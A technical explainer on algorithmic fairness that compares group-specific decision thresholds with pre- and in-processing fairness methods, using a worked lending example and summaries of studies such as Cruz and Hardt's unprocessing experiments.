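A lender can reach more points by adding randomness. It can set two thresholds for a group, accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one and flip a weighted coin for people in between. The coin's weight determines where the group lands on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve. Such mixtures can reach every point in the curve's convex hull, which is the region between the diagonal and the curve after straight lines have filled in any dents. Both groups can reach the points that lie in both hulls, and the most accurate of these points gives the best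 equalized odds rule.

In the lender's case, the threshold of 0.5 gives A a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%. B can have 10% and 60% with the same threshold, or 40% and 90% with a threshold of 0.4, but neither matches. If the lender accepts each B applicant with a score of 0.4 with probability 2/3, B also gets 30% and 80%, and overall accuracy is 75%. (The lender could avoid the coin by rejecting A's applicants with a score of 0.6, which gives both groups 10% and 60% at the same accuracy. Real curves rarely cross at such a convenient point.)

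Equal opportunity only requires the groups' true positive rates to match, so the lender doesn't need to randomize decisions if the ROC curves are continuous. The lender can choose any true positive rate and find the threshold that reaches it in each group.

The construction also shows a weakness of equalized odds, because the group with the worst predictions limits the result for everyone. The upper edge of the intersection follows whichever group's curve is lower at each false positive rate. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that a post-processed rule performs no better than the weakest group's predictor, and often worse. Where one group has a higher curve, the lender must make worse decisions about that group than its scores allow. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an incentive to collect better data on the groups that a model predicts badly, but until then, exact equality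 lowers accuracy for one group without raising it for the other.

### What if the scores are only nearly right?

Nobody has the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues therefore proved that good estimates are enough. Compare the model's scores with the true probabilities by asking, for each group, each outcome and each possible threshold, what share of people score above the threshold. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two answers. Then the model's scores yield an equalized odds rule with

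$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{error of the best fair rule}+2\sqrt{2}\,d,$$

and the same bound holds for equal opportunity.

The guarantee has three conditions. Developers must train the model to estimate probabilities, for example by minimizing squared error, and not just to make correct decisions. The estimates must be close to the true probabilities, which takes enough data and a flexible enough model. Finally, the group label must be available when the decision is made, because Menon and Williamson showed that without it the best threshold can vary from person to person.

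Even when the conditions hold, the bound is loose. A $d$ of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2.8 percentage points, and a $d$ of 0.05 allows up to 14. Published methods often differ by only a point or two, so the theorem gives a reason why thresholds should do well, but it can't be used to predict which method will do better when the results are close.

### A case where post-processing fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed a case in which post-processing does no better than guessing, although an accurate and fair classifier exists. In a lending version, half of all applicants repay. Nine in ten repayers belong to group A, and nine in ten defaulters belong to group B. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a clean credit record. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether their record is clean. These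 figures imply the following probabilities.

| Applicant | True probability of repaying |
|---|---|
| Group A, clean record | 97% |
| Group A, poor record | 69% |
| Group B, clean record | 31% |
| Group B, poor record | 3% |

A classifier trained only to minimize mistakes accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in B. It is right 90% of the time but violates equalized odds as much as possible. Suppose a post-processing step receives only these decisions and the group labels. It can't distinguish between people in the same group, so it can equalize the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Accepting everyone with a clean record would have satisfied equalized odds exactly with 80% accuracy.

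The first condition fails because the classifier learned decisions instead of probabilities, so it lost the difference between 97% and 69%. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the same thing happens with hinge loss, the training objective of support vector machines. If the lender had kept the four probabilities in the table, thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B would have accepted exactly the applicants with clean records.

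Their other example does use squared error, but limits the model to a single input. The group label predicts better than the credit record, so the model uses the label and gives everyone in A a score of 0.9 and everyone in B a score of 0.1. Post-processing again cannot distinguish between people in the same group. An in-processing method with the same limit would use the credit record, because its training objective penalizes using the group label.

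### How much room this leaves for in-processing

The single-input example shows why calibration is not enough. A score is calibrated if it equals the proportion of people receiving it who have the outcome. The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but they are far from the individual probabilities because the model was too restricted to use the credit record.

Poor calibration is not always a problem. If a model overstates everyone's chances of repaying in B without changing their order, B's ROC curve stays the same. A lender who chooses the thresholds by looking at actual repayment rates will correct for the error, but one who calculates them from the scores with a formula will not.

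The harmful errors are those that rank people in the wrong order or erase differences between them. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to some people in B whose true probability is 0.3 and to others whose true probability is 0.7. No threshold can separate them. This could happen if B is small and a simple model mostly learns the patterns in A. A fairness constraint during training might make the model give more weight to B and learn the difference. But a more flexible model without the constraint might learn it too, so if in-processing does better in such a case, the baseline model may have been too simple.

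The counterexample is also extreme, since group membership predicts repayment better than anything else the lender knows. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race to their risk model did not improve how well it ranked defendants. Logistic regression and gradient boosting also normally produce probabilities. The risk seems greatest for short scorecards with few inputs and for systems that pass on a yes or no without the underlying score.

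Woodworth and colleagues' remedy is to train a classifier on half the data with an approximate fairness constraint, then post-process it on the other half. Post-processing a classifier with a fairness violation of $\alpha$ raises its error by at most $\alpha$, so a classifier that training has already made nearly fair loses little accuracy. They also proved that constrained training alone can leave a larger violation than necessary, which is why the remedy includes post-processing. Because the training step is computationally intractable in general, they proposed a weaker fairness criterion.

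### Which criteria the result extends to

Later work has turned these results into explicit formulas. A Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one possible for someone who knows the true probabilities, and a fair Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one that meets a given constraint. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, derived the thresholds for demographic parity with any permitted gap. If A is the group with the higher acceptance rate,

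$$t_A=\frac12+\frac{\tau}{2p_A},\qquad t_B=\frac12-\frac{\tau}{2p_B},$$

where a single number $\tau$ controls both thresholds. Their method, FairBayes, trains an ordinary model with the group label as an input and then searches for the smallest $\tau$ that brings the gap within the limit. The search is easy because the difference between the acceptance rates never grows as $\tau$ increases. They extended the theory to equal opportunity, predictive equality and equal overall accuracy.

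Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, largely replaced that paper with a more general treatment. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms, with accuracy in place of power and the fairness gap in place of the false-alarm rate. The lemma applies whenever the gap is a weighted sum of the decisions, and for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality it leads to one threshold per group. They also proved that the frontier is convex, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The loss is constant when the frontier is a straight line, as in the lender example.

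The 2024 paper also shows that pre-processing and in-processing can lead to the same rule. Suppose the best threshold for B is 0.4. Developers could give B's repayers a weight of 0.6 in the training data and its defaulters a weight of 0.4. This raises the estimated chance of repaying from 40% to 50% for an applicant at the threshold, so an ordinary model with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as a threshold of 0.4 on the original data. Penalizing the two kinds of mistake differently during training has the same effect. With perfect estimates, an ideal method at any of the three stages would produce group-specific thresholds, so a more elaborate method can only outperform them by estimating something more accurately.

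For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues give a formula with one fixed threshold per group and no randomization. This is hard to reconcile with the ROC construction. If one group's curve lies entirely above the other's, two fixed thresholds can match both error rates exactly only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and allowing a very small gap hardly helps. The randomized rule is therefore safer to rely on when the constraint is strict.

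Recent papers build on the threshold result. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses it to describe the best achievable trade-off, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) builds a new method around group-dependent thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers fairness for several attributes at once, where the optimal rule corrects the ordinary threshold by an amount that can vary by person.

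Some applications need to meet several fairness criteria at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the method of intersecting ROC hulls to handle demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Predictive parity requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to repay in each group. Meeting all three criteria exactly is generally impossible, so the method allows small gaps and finds the best point for each group within them. The resulting rule again mixes thresholds on an existing model's scores. Jiang and Dobriban warn that the estimated thresholds can be very sensitive to noise in small samples.

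Simple thresholds do fall short on a criterion called sufficiency, which requires people who receive the same decision to be equally likely to repay, regardless of group. The lender's single threshold comes close to meeting it. In both groups, 80% of accepted applicants would repay, but among rejected applicants, 30% would repay in A and only 23% in B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) showed that thresholding can violate sufficiency even when the scores are the true probabilities. The paper worked out which combinations of these repayment rates are achievable and found the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency, which may be randomized. The algorithm is still post-processing and requires only group labels and scores that are calibrated within each group.

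## Have later fairness methods improved on group-specific thresholds?

A large study by Cruz and Hardt found no method that beat thresholds, although a well-known and much smaller study by Agarwal and colleagues supported in-processing. Many researchers expect in-processing to find better compromises because it optimizes accuracy and fairness together, while a threshold method has to work with a finished model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists this joint optimization as the main advantage of in-processing. Theory favors thresholds when the model's scores are nearly correct, but experiments are needed to determine how close real scores come.

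### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues objected that post-processing needs the group label when making a decision and isn't guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. Their alternative is the two-player game described earlier, which they call a reduction because it turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

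The method adds errors and fairness penalties into one total. Let $Q$ be a classifier, which may be a random mixture of several. For each fairness gap $k$, let $c_k$ be the largest gap allowed and $\lambda_k$ the penalty on any excess. The total is

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{error}(Q)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(\text{gap}_k(Q)-c_k\big).$$

One player, the learner, chooses the classifier and wants a low total. The other, the auditor, chooses the penalties, up to a fixed budget $B$, and wants a high one. If a gap is too large, the auditor can raise the total by penalizing it. If every gap is within its limit, the auditor can do no better than set all the penalties to zero, and only the errors count. The learner's best strategy is therefore to keep the gaps within their limits and make as few errors as possible. Each round has three steps:

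1. The auditor sets the penalties. The penalty on a gap grows exponentially as the excess builds up over the rounds, and it shrinks when the gap falls below its limit.
2. The learner turns the penalties into a cost of accepting and a cost of rejecting each person in the training data, then trains an ordinary classifier to minimize the total cost.
3. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and penalties so far. It stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by choosing differently.

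In the lender example, this game again produces group-specific thresholds. Suppose the auditor sets a penalty of $x$ on group A for being above the overall acceptance rate, and the same penalty on group B for being below it. Each group is half of the applicants, so accepting someone in A adds a penalty equal to $2x$ errors, and accepting someone in B reduces the penalty by the same amount. Accepting an applicant whose probability of repaying is $\eta$ adds $1-\eta$ errors on average, and rejecting them adds $\eta$. The learner therefore accepts people in A when $\eta \ge 0.5+x$ and people in B when $\eta \ge 0.5-x$.

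When $x$ is just below 0.1, the learner makes the lender's original decisions, which are 77% accurate and give A an acceptance rate 30 points higher than B's. When $x$ is just above 0.1, it rejects A's applicants with a score of 0.6 and accepts B's with a score of 0.4. Accuracy falls to 72%, and B's acceptance rate is 20 points higher than A's. No single penalty gives parity, so the auditor keeps moving $x$ back and forth across 0.1. In the long run, the learner produces the 77% classifier in about 40% of rounds and the 72% classifier in the other 60%. A random mixture in those proportions accepts 48% of each group and is 74% accurate, the same as the best thresholds.

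Agarwal and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling error, the final mixture has an error rate at most $2\nu$ higher than that of the best fair classifier in its model family, and exceeds each fairness limit by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. The comparison is only within that family, so if the learner can only train linear models, the result is close to the best fair mixture of linear models but may still be worse than thresholds on a more flexible model.

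They tested their reductions method on Adult, COMPAS, a set of 20,649 law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census with 60,420 records. They trained logistic regression and gradient boosting, and gave every method the group label as an input. They compared their method with post-processing, reweighting and relabeling near the decision boundary (the "massaging" described earlier), and reported that it "dominates or matches" the others, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting was efficient but often left large gaps, and relabeling often did worse on both accuracy and fairness. Post-processing closed the gaps almost completely, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a statistically indistinguishable gap.

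"Statistically indistinguishable" is a loose standard here because the COMPAS test set had fewer than 2,000 people. In a sample that small, two acceptance gaps can differ by several points without a clear statistical difference. The reductions method may therefore have made fewer errors partly because it left a slightly larger gap. Agarwal and colleagues also ran their own method with limits from 0.001 to 0.1 but ran post-processing only at exact equality, so they had no threshold results for comparison over most of that range.

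### Unprocessing

A fair comparison has to avoid the two errors that Cruz and Hardt identified, which are comparing methods that violate the fairness constraint to different degrees and comparing methods that use different underlying models. Running the threshold method at the same level of violation as the other method fixes the first error. The second is harder to fix because a fairness-trained model has no obvious unconstrained version to compare with an ordinary model.

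Their solution, unprocessing, roughly reverses post-processing. It keeps the scores of a fairness-trained model but resets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy alone. Let $\pi_r(f)$ be the most accurate decisions that thresholds can produce from the scores of model $f$ with a fairness violation of at most $r$. Unprocessing is $\pi_\infty(f)$, which puts no limit on the violation.

Suppose the lender retrains its model with the weights from the earlier example, 0.6 on B's repayers and 0.4 on its defaulters. B's scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.93, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.14. With a single threshold of 0.5, the new model accepts 60 people from each group and is right 74% of the time. The old model was right 77% of the time but had a 30-point gap, so neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing raises B's threshold to between 0.50 and 0.69, and accuracy returns to 77% because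 retraining only moved B's scores and left the model with the same information.

If unprocessing had raised the new model's accuracy to 79%, its scores would have been better than the old ones, and the lender should have used them with or without a fairness constraint. If accuracy had risen to only 75%, thresholds on the old scores would probably have given a better compromise. Cruz and Hardt hypothesized that the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions would also give the best decisions at every level of fairness. Woodworth and colleagues had already constructed cases where this is false, so Cruz and Hardt tested whether it holds on real data.

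### Approximate equalized odds as a linear program

To compare methods at the same violation, Cruz and Hardt needed an efficient way to find the best thresholds for any $r$. With exact equalized odds, all groups share one point on the ROC graph, so the search involves only two numbers. When some violation is allowed, each group $s$ can have its own false positive rate $x_s$ and true positive rate $y_s$. Let $n_{s0}$ be the share of all applicants who are in group $s$ and would default, and $n_{s1}$ the share who are in the group and would repay. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the problem is to minimize

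$$\sum_s \big[\,n_{s0}\,x_s+n_{s1}\,(1-y_s)\,\big]$$

subject to

$$|x_a-x_b|\le r,\quad |y_a-y_b|\le r \ \text{ for every pair of groups}, \qquad (x_s,y_s)\in H_s,$$

where $H_s$ is the convex hull of the group's ROC curve. The sum counts false positives and missed repayers. A hull estimated from data is a polygon with straight sides, so every condition is linear and standard software can find the exact optimum. Each group's point then translates into one threshold or a random mixture of thresholds.

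In the lender example, exact equalized odds gave 75% accuracy by accepting two thirds of B's applicants with a score of 0.4. With $r=0.10$, the best rule accepts only one third of them, and accuracy rises to 76%. With $r=0.20$, the original single threshold is allowed, and accuracy reaches 77%. Allowing a small violation can also reduce the need for randomness. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plotted, a violation of 0.05 was enough for every group to have a fixed threshold. They released the method as the Python package error-parity.

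### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt combined five fairness methods with four ordinary learning algorithms: gradient boosting, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression.

| Fairness method | Stage | Algorithms combined with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | All four |
| Learning Fair Representations | Pre-processing | All four |
| Correlation remover, which strips out linear correlations between the inputs and the group | Pre-processing | All four |
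| Reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues | In-processing | All four |
| Grid search, which tries a fixed set of penalties instead of playing the game | In-processing | All except neural networks |
| FairGBM, gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints | In-processing | Gradient boosting |

This gives 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the number of trees), so every evaluation compared 1,000 models. The 11 evaluations covered six datasets. Ten used the five Folktables tasks, each once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The other used a US survey of medical spending with 49,075 records to predict whether someone would use medical services at least ten times in a year.

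For each evaluation, Cruz and Hardt trained all 1,000 models on 60% of the data. They then unprocessed every model on a separate 20% and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. On the same 20%, they found the best thresholds for that model at each permitted level of fairness violation, in steps of 0.01. They evaluated the resulting decisions, along with the original decisions of all 1,000 models, on the remaining 20%. They split the medical survey slightly differently, using a later panel as the test set.

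In all 11 evaluations, group-specific thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness violation, within 95% confidence intervals. The other models included those trained with the reductions method and FairGBM, which gave the best results of the five fairness methods. Learning Fair Representations could nearly eliminate the gaps between groups, but it lost a lot of accuracy.

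Easy tasks do not fully explain the result. With four racial groups, the most accurate model for ACSIncome had a violation of 0.38, so there was a large gap to close. With only Black and white people in the data, the violation was 0.16. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the violation with two groups was below 0.01 before any fairness method was applied, so those two evaluations provide little evidence about how well methods close gaps.

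The result is also less precise on the medical survey. With 15,675 test records and accuracy around 85%, sampling error alone is roughly half a percentage point in either direction, and the gaps between groups are even harder to measure. On ACSIncome, with over 300,000 test records, the sampling error is less than 0.2 points. A match "within confidence intervals" therefore rules out all but tiny improvements on the large census tasks, but a fairness method could have been half a point better on the medical survey without Cruz and Hardt detecting it.

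### Did fairness training produce the best scores?

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model in the main experiment had itself been trained with a fairness method. It was gradient boosting with the correlation remover on ACSTravelTime and ACSEmployment, and gradient boosting with grid search on ACSMobility. The winning thresholds on these tasks therefore used scores that a team without fairness methods would not have had. On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, the most accurate model was an ordinary gradient boosting model.

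Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have an advantage over ordinary models because they use far more computing power in training. They also cite research suggesting that fairness constraints can help a model learn from noisy labels or cope with changes in the data. In their view, a fairness-trained model that outperforms ordinary models after unprocessing does so because it estimates risk better, so its scores are useful at any level of fairness.

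The computing explanation fits grid search, which takes ten to a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary model, but it fits the correlation remover less well, since that takes only somewhat longer. Chance may be a simpler explanation. Six of the 20 combinations used gradient boosting, and only one of them was ordinary gradient boosting. If Learning Fair Representations is left out as uncompetitive and the other five produced equally good scores, a fairness-trained model would come first on four tasks out of five by chance. Two plots in the appendix also show different winners for ACSEmployment, the correlation remover in one and grid search in the other, both with an accuracy of 83.1%. That may be a labeling mistake, but it would also make sense if the top models were nearly tied.

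Cruz and Hardt compared fairness-trained and ordinary models more directly on ACSIncome. Before unprocessing, the two kinds of model hardly overlapped on a plot of accuracy against fairness violation. Afterwards, they formed overlapping clusters, which suggests that both kinds of training had produced similar scores.

### What the study did not test

The study covers only equalized odds and tabular data. Gradient boosting estimates probabilities very well from tabular data, and thresholds should work best in theory when those estimates are good. Images and text are harder, and Cruz and Hardt left them for future work. They also tested only five fairness methods, because few of the hundreds of published methods have code that others can readily use. An untested method could be better, but showing this would require a comparison with equally good scores and equal fairness violations.

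Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, provide some evidence on demographic parity. They compared group-specific thresholds with an in-processing method by Suyun Liu and Luis Vicente that searches for a whole trade-off frontier at once. Both methods used the Adult data, with 5,000 records for training and 40,222 for testing. Applying separate thresholds for men and women to a plain logistic regression, trained without sex as an input, produced a clearly better frontier than Liu and Vicente's method.

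The threshold rule had an advantage because it used sex when making decisions and the in-processing method did not, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The in-processing method was less accurate even when the goal was maximum accuracy, where the best threshold is the same for both sexes and knowing a person's sex shouldn't help. Wilms and Heitz found that it had learned a blurred version of the threshold, accepting some people below the cut-off and rejecting some above it. At an acceptance gap of 0.05, its blurred thresholds differed between men and women, even though it never received their sex.

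Wilms and Heitz chose the best threshold pairs on the test data, which overstates the threshold rule's performance. The effect should be small because the test set has 40,222 records.

They also found that the best rule for one group can be to accept people *below* a threshold instead of above it. This can happen when a fairness measure counts the benefit or harm of a decision, not just the decision itself. For example, a medical treatment may save people who have a disease and harm people who don't. The rule still uses one threshold per group, but software that only searches for minimum scores would miss it. Their proof covers any single fairness score, but not equalized odds, which combines two.

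### Newer methods that claim to beat thresholds

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports one of the larger gains. The method adds a training penalty for differences between the groups' predictions. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, it reached 83.3% accuracy with an equalized odds gap of 2.3 points, compared with 80.3% and 2.1 points for equalized odds post-processing. The gaps are close enough for a fair comparison, so the study largely avoids one of the two errors.

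The comparison doesn't include either model's unconstrained accuracy, so the three-point advantage could come from better scores rather than the training penalty. Unprocessing the new model and then applying thresholds to its scores would show how much of the advantage comes from the penalty. Without that test, the result is weak evidence against thresholds.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, by Maaya Sakata and Kazuto Fukuchi, makes a more careful comparison. Their method keeps the thresholds of FairBayes, the method by Zeng and colleagues, but trains the model to produce scores that suit them. When a lender relaxes exact parity, the thresholds move back toward 0.5 and some decisions change. Each change adds $|2\eta-1|$ correct decisions on average. The gain is largest when many people have scores close to the exact-parity threshold,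 because their decisions change first and each change adds a lot. The method therefore rewards the model for moving scores toward that threshold as well as for predicting well.

Sakata and Fukuchi tested demographic parity on two tabular datasets and two sets of face photographs. The photograph tasks were to predict whether people had rated a face as attractive (CelebA) and whether the person was at least 30 (UTKFace). They compared whole frontiers by hypervolume, the area between a frontier and a fixed point with low accuracy and a large gap, where larger is better. The table gives averages over five runs. EPO and FairBiNN are in-processing methods that train a separate model for each point on the frontier.

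| Dataset | FairBayes thresholds | New method | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

The new method had a higher average hypervolume than FairBayes on all four datasets. But the difference is hard to translate into accuracy, because hypervolume depends on how the axes are scaled. Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The median difference was 0.093 on CelebA, 0.026 on UTKFace, 0.024 on Adult and only 0.002 on COMPAS. When plotted, the new method's frontier on Adult was not clearly better than FairBayes's.

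EPO and FairBiNN also beat thresholds in five of the eight comparisons in the table, partly because hypervolume counts only a method's best points. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore added a second measure that penalizes bad points, and on that measure FairBayes beat both in-processing methods on every dataset.

Each method covered a range of violations, so this study avoids comparing exact parity with partial parity, but it only partly controls for the underlying model. All the methods had similar network architectures, but the new method trained its scores differently and took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as FairBayes. Sakata and Fukuchi didn't unprocess the new method's models, so its scores may simply have been better for every purpose. The theory also suggests that better scores explain the gain, because no method could improve on thresholds applied to perfect scores. The clearest improvement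 was on CelebA, and models probably estimate probabilities less well from photographs than from census tables. Images are therefore the most promising place to look for a real advantage over thresholds.

Woodworth and colleagues proposed combining fairness training with thresholds. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested this on ACSIncome and on ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian exam results, by training with an in-processing method until the gap fell below a set level and then switching to post-processing. The combination improved results slightly in some cases, but it usually performed somewhere between the two methods used alone.

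Thresholds also did well in *Where to Intervene?*, which trained models on synthetic records generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing reduced the gaps most consistently and offered the best compromises between fairness and accuracy. Equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification were reliable, but calibrated equalized odds was erratic, as it had been in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

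### Meeting several criteria at once

Some newer methods improve on ordinary thresholds by meeting criteria that the thresholds were not designed for. Benger and Ligett tested their rule for achieving sufficiency on California's ACSIncome data, with sex as the protected attribute. Over 100 random splits, it averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the unconstrained classifier. The scores were not perfectly calibrated on new data, so the rule may not have achieved sufficiency exactly.

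Enforcing more fairness criteria at once can reduce accuracy much more. Jiang and Dobriban aimed for gaps of at most 0.05 in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive parity simultaneously. They compared their method with linear post-processing, a recent method related to group-specific thresholds. They set linear post-processing to control either demographic parity or equalized odds. The results below are averages over 50 runs, with two racial groups in COMPAS and five in ACSIncome.

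| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS acceptance gap | COMPAS predictive parity gap | ACSIncome accuracy | ACSIncome acceptance gap | ACSIncome predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 68% | 0.28 | 0.07 | 79% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Linear post-processing for demographic parity | 67% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 78% | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Linear post-processing for equalized odds | 67% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 78% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
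| Jiang and Dobriban, four criteria | 61% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 69% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

All the post-processing methods started from the same neural network's scores and had the same tolerance for the criteria they controlled, so the comparison avoids both errors Cruz and Hardt identified. It shows that controlling one criterion can worsen another. On ACSIncome, closing the acceptance gap widened the predictive parity gap from 0.23 to 0.35. The new method gives up another nine points of accuracy on ACSIncome to meet more criteria, rather than giving more accuracy for the same fairness.

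An older method designed for several criteria at once also met the four targets on COMPAS, but with only 50% accuracy, 11 points below Jiang and Dobriban's method. Jiang and Dobriban counted a target as met if the average gap was within two standard deviations of it, which was generous to both methods. Their own method's predictive parity gap was 0.07, above the 0.05 target, and the older method's gaps varied so much between runs that it would have passed with far larger averages.

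On ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban came within a percentage point of the best test accuracy possible from post-processing the same scores, so most of the accuracy loss comes from the fairness criteria rather than their algorithm. In another experiment, they used a looser tolerance of 0.10 but required three rates to be similar across groups: the true positive rate, the proportion of actual positives among accepted people, and the same proportion among rejected people. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the acceptance gap, which they did not constrain, doubled to 0.48. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 63% of the time on the national data, although it would not meet all three criteria.

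## Does a well-tuned ordinary model do as well as a fairness method?

Group-specific thresholds are simple, but they still impose a fairness constraint. A team could instead train the best unconstrained model it can. In several large benchmarks, such a model did about as well as specialized fairness methods. However, most of these benchmarks measure fairness mainly by accuracy within each group, where an unconstrained model should do well.

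With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender's decisions are right 76% of the time in group A and 78% in group B. This accuracy gap is only two points, even though the acceptance gap is 30 points and the equalized odds violation is 0.20. The fairness method, which lowers B's threshold to 0.4, closes the acceptance gap but reduces accuracy in B to 72%. This doubles the accuracy gap to four points and lowers worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, from 76% to 72%.

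If the scores are correct probabilities and the model takes each person's group as an input, a threshold of 0.5 gives each group the most accurate decisions possible from those scores, so no fairness method can raise worst-group accuracy.

### Tree ensembles on tabular data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets and trained more than 340,000 configurations. The datasets ranged from German Credit, with 1,000 records, to a version of ACSIncome with 499,350. Two binary attributes, such as race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups.

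Four of the model types were unconstrained tree ensembles (random forests and three versions of gradient boosting). Another three were logistic regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks. Three were fairness methods (Learning Fair Representations, the reductions method and equalized odds post-processing). Gardner and colleagues used gradient boosting as the underlying model for all three fairness methods and tuned its settings too.

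The other seven came from research on robust learning, which tries to protect a model's performance on its hardest cases. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a numerical penalty for bad predictions, over everyone in the data. Group DRO, a well-known robust method, minimizes the average loss in whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

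where $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Some other robust methods don't use group labels and concentrate on the people with the highest losses.

The tree ensembles matched or beat the fairness and robust methods on all eight datasets in overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, was significantly more accurate than the DRO methods, both overall and in the worst group. Other methods had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, a robust method on Adult and the reductions method on Communities and Crime. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both models gave up some overall accuracy.

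The comparison with robust methods partly reflects the choice of model. Robust training needs a model that gradient descent can adjust, so all seven methods used neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the training.

The fairness methods did use gradient boosting, so that comparison is more even. But these methods aim to equalize acceptance rates or error rates, and Gardner and colleagues judged them mainly on accuracy. As with the lender's thresholds, a method could equalize those rates as intended and still score worse than an ordinary model.

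In the study, models with high overall accuracy usually had high worst-group accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.87. Gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds also tended to move together (0.79), but correlations between different kinds of measure were mostly weak. Choosing the most accurate tree ensemble is therefore a good way to protect accuracy in every group, but it doesn't ensure demographic parity or equalized odds.

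### Can tuning alone make a model fairer?

Two models can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different people, so one may have a smaller gap than the other. A team that trains many versions of an ordinary model could look for one that is both accurate and fair. Perrone and Archambeau (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, automated this search. Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier training runs to decide which settings to try next. The fair version works as follows:

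1. Train a few models with different settings, and record each one's accuracy and fairness gap.
2. Fit one statistical model that predicts accuracy from the settings and, as *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) explains, a second one for the fairness constraint.
3. For each untried setting, multiply the expected improvement in accuracy by the probability that the gap will be within the limit.
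4. Train a model with the highest-scoring setting, add the result to the records and repeat.

Perrone and Archambeau used this search on random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. Changing only the settings gave results competitive with methods that enforce fairness during training, and better than pre-processing methods that learn fair representations. They also found that models with stronger regularization tended to be less biased. Regularization keeps a model simple so it doesn't memorize its training data.

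Some of this gain may arise simply because strong regularization pulls everyone's score toward the average, which shrinks the gaps. The Fairea baseline reduces gaps in a similar way, by overwriting predictions with a constant answer. Tuning also can't remove a gap that accurate predictions create. In the lender example, any model with accurate scores and a threshold of 0.5 will have an acceptance gap of about 30 points.

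Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, used tuning to find out how much fairness they could gain without losing accuracy. They trained 96 unconstrained neural networks with different settings and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks for each of two in-processing methods, combining the same 96 settings with ten levels of emphasis on fairness. They chose the fairest of these networks that was at least as accurate as the unconstrained one on validation data.

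The table shows the test results for one of the methods, adversarial debiasing. This method trains a second network to predict a person's group from the main network's outputs, and trains the main network to make that harder. The HHP dataset covers 171,070 patients, and the task is to predict whether an index of mortality risk is above zero.

| Dataset and attribute | Unconstrained accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Unconstrained acceptance gap | Adversarial acceptance gap |
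|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68.8% | 69.4% | 0.145 | 0.026 |
| Adult, sex | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.184 | 0.149 |
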